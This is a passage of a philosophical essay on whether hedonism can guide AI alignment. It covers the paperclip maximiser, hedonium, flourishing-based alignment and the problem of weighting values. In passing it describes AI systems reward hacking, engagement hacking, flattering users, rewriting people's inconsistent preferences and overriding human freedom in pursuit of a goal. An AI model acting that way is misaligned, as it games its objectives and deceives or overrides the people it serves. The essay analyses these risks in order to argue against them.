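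The designers could list secret interference as an evil worth −50. The secret method would then score 165, which is less than the open one, but 36 more units of pleasure would put it ahead again. A real limit has to rule out certain acts instead of just counting their badness in the total, as in the case of the innocent victim of a crowd's pleasure.

A modest target does not supply such a limit either. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make a million paperclips. Because it can never be absolutely certain that it has counted correctly, it might keep making more, or build an enormous computer to check. IEET's summary expresses uncertainty about what to make of such far-fetched possibilities. More simply, a target sets how much the machine should produce but does not restrict what it may do to produce it.

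### Flourishing as the goal

Recent work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, tends to treat pleasure as one good among several. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group from universities and the AI developers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think the field has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. They think it should also help people to flourish. They describe flourishing as covering health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships, and cite work in neuroscience that treats it as more than the presence of pleasure or the absence of distress.

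They also warn against systems that treat wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise, because people should decide for themselves how to live. This objection would apply equally to a system that maximised everybody's virtue, so it is not specific to hedonism. A user could presumably ask for help getting as much pleasure as possible, but the system should not make that choice for her.

Laukkonen and colleagues want users to be able to choose a system that helps them align their immediate actions with their deeper goals. They hope to correct failures such as engagement hacking, in which a system works to keep people using it, and sycophancy, in which it tells them what they want to hear. A flattered user may feel pleased now and make worse decisions later. A hedonist can also object to flattery if it leaves the user with less pleasure overall. The distinction between wellbeing and momentary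 satisfaction, which Hibbard had already drawn in 2002, therefore doesn't favour either hedonism or the case against it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and doubts that anyone could write down a complete goal. People rely on many values without noticing them, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgetting that he needed to eat. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A simple measure leaves out most of those limits. In Heylighen's view, this is why reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to a high reward, is a real problem.

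Heylighen is more optimistic about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values from the text they learn from. He thinks they have no goals of their own, and that the main task is to make them apply those values well. But a model that has absorbed human values can still act against them if its later training rewards something else, and his own account of reward hacking gives a reason to worry about this.

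### The hedonist's answer

One answer is to welcome hedonium, which *Hedonium is AI alignment* describes as a universe of devices that simulate an enlightened monk at the height of bliss. The essay argues that people who come to understand hedonium will find they want it, without claiming that it would be objectively good. This argument is easy to test and refute, because anyone who understands hedonium and still prefers friends and music is a counterexample. A hedonist about value has a stronger position, since she can say that such a person prefers something worse.

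A hedonist can also say that the usual examples are unfair because everybody dies in them. A fairer test would use an empty galaxy that nobody could ever visit. The machine can fill it either with hedonium or with civilisations whose people love, learn and make things, but whose total pleasure is slightly lower. Nobody loses anything either way. I would still choose the civilisations, but less confidently than I would refuse to let the machine kill us all, so part of the horror at Bostrom's scenario does come from the killing.

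A more cautious hedonist might tell the machine to protect freedom, knowledge and friendship because they are reliable sources of pleasure. That is sensible for a machine of modest abilities, but a powerful happiness maximiser would look for better sources. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes pleasure, truth, knowledge and beauty. The article says that a powerful machine maximising only happiness would find that the best outcome was a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. To keep freedom safe, the designers would have to make the machine value freedom for its own sake or forbid the machine to take it away. The hedonist can recommend either as a precaution, but she must then hope that the machine never acts on her own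 theory of value.

### Choosing the weights

The hedonist's best reply may be that critics of hedonism have no workable alternative. Heylighen describes a shopper who cares about sustainability, safety, beauty, price and much else. Even with only 24 criteria, the shopper would have to score each product on all of them and then decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. It may not even be valid to add the scores together. He thinks computer programs that make such calculations seldom do better than an experienced person, even for narrow decisions in business and engineering.

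The choice matters in the two-good example because the machine will follow whichever formula it is given. Designers who are unsure whether value is a sum or a product therefore cannot find out by watching it. They could ask people to compare particular outcomes and infer a formula from the answers, but people's comparisons are sometimes inconsistent. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine told to satisfy inconsistent preferences might rewrite them if that were easier than satisfying them.

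Laukkonen and colleagues would let people choose their own weights, which works well when the choice affects only the person making it. A woman who cares more about music than comfort can have an assistant that plans her evenings accordingly. But a system that helps a city decide whether to build a clinic or a concert hall on an empty site needs a single set of weights for all its residents. A hedonist would tell it to compare the pleasure and pain that each building would lead to, but she would still have to decide how much music makes up for an hour of untreated pain.
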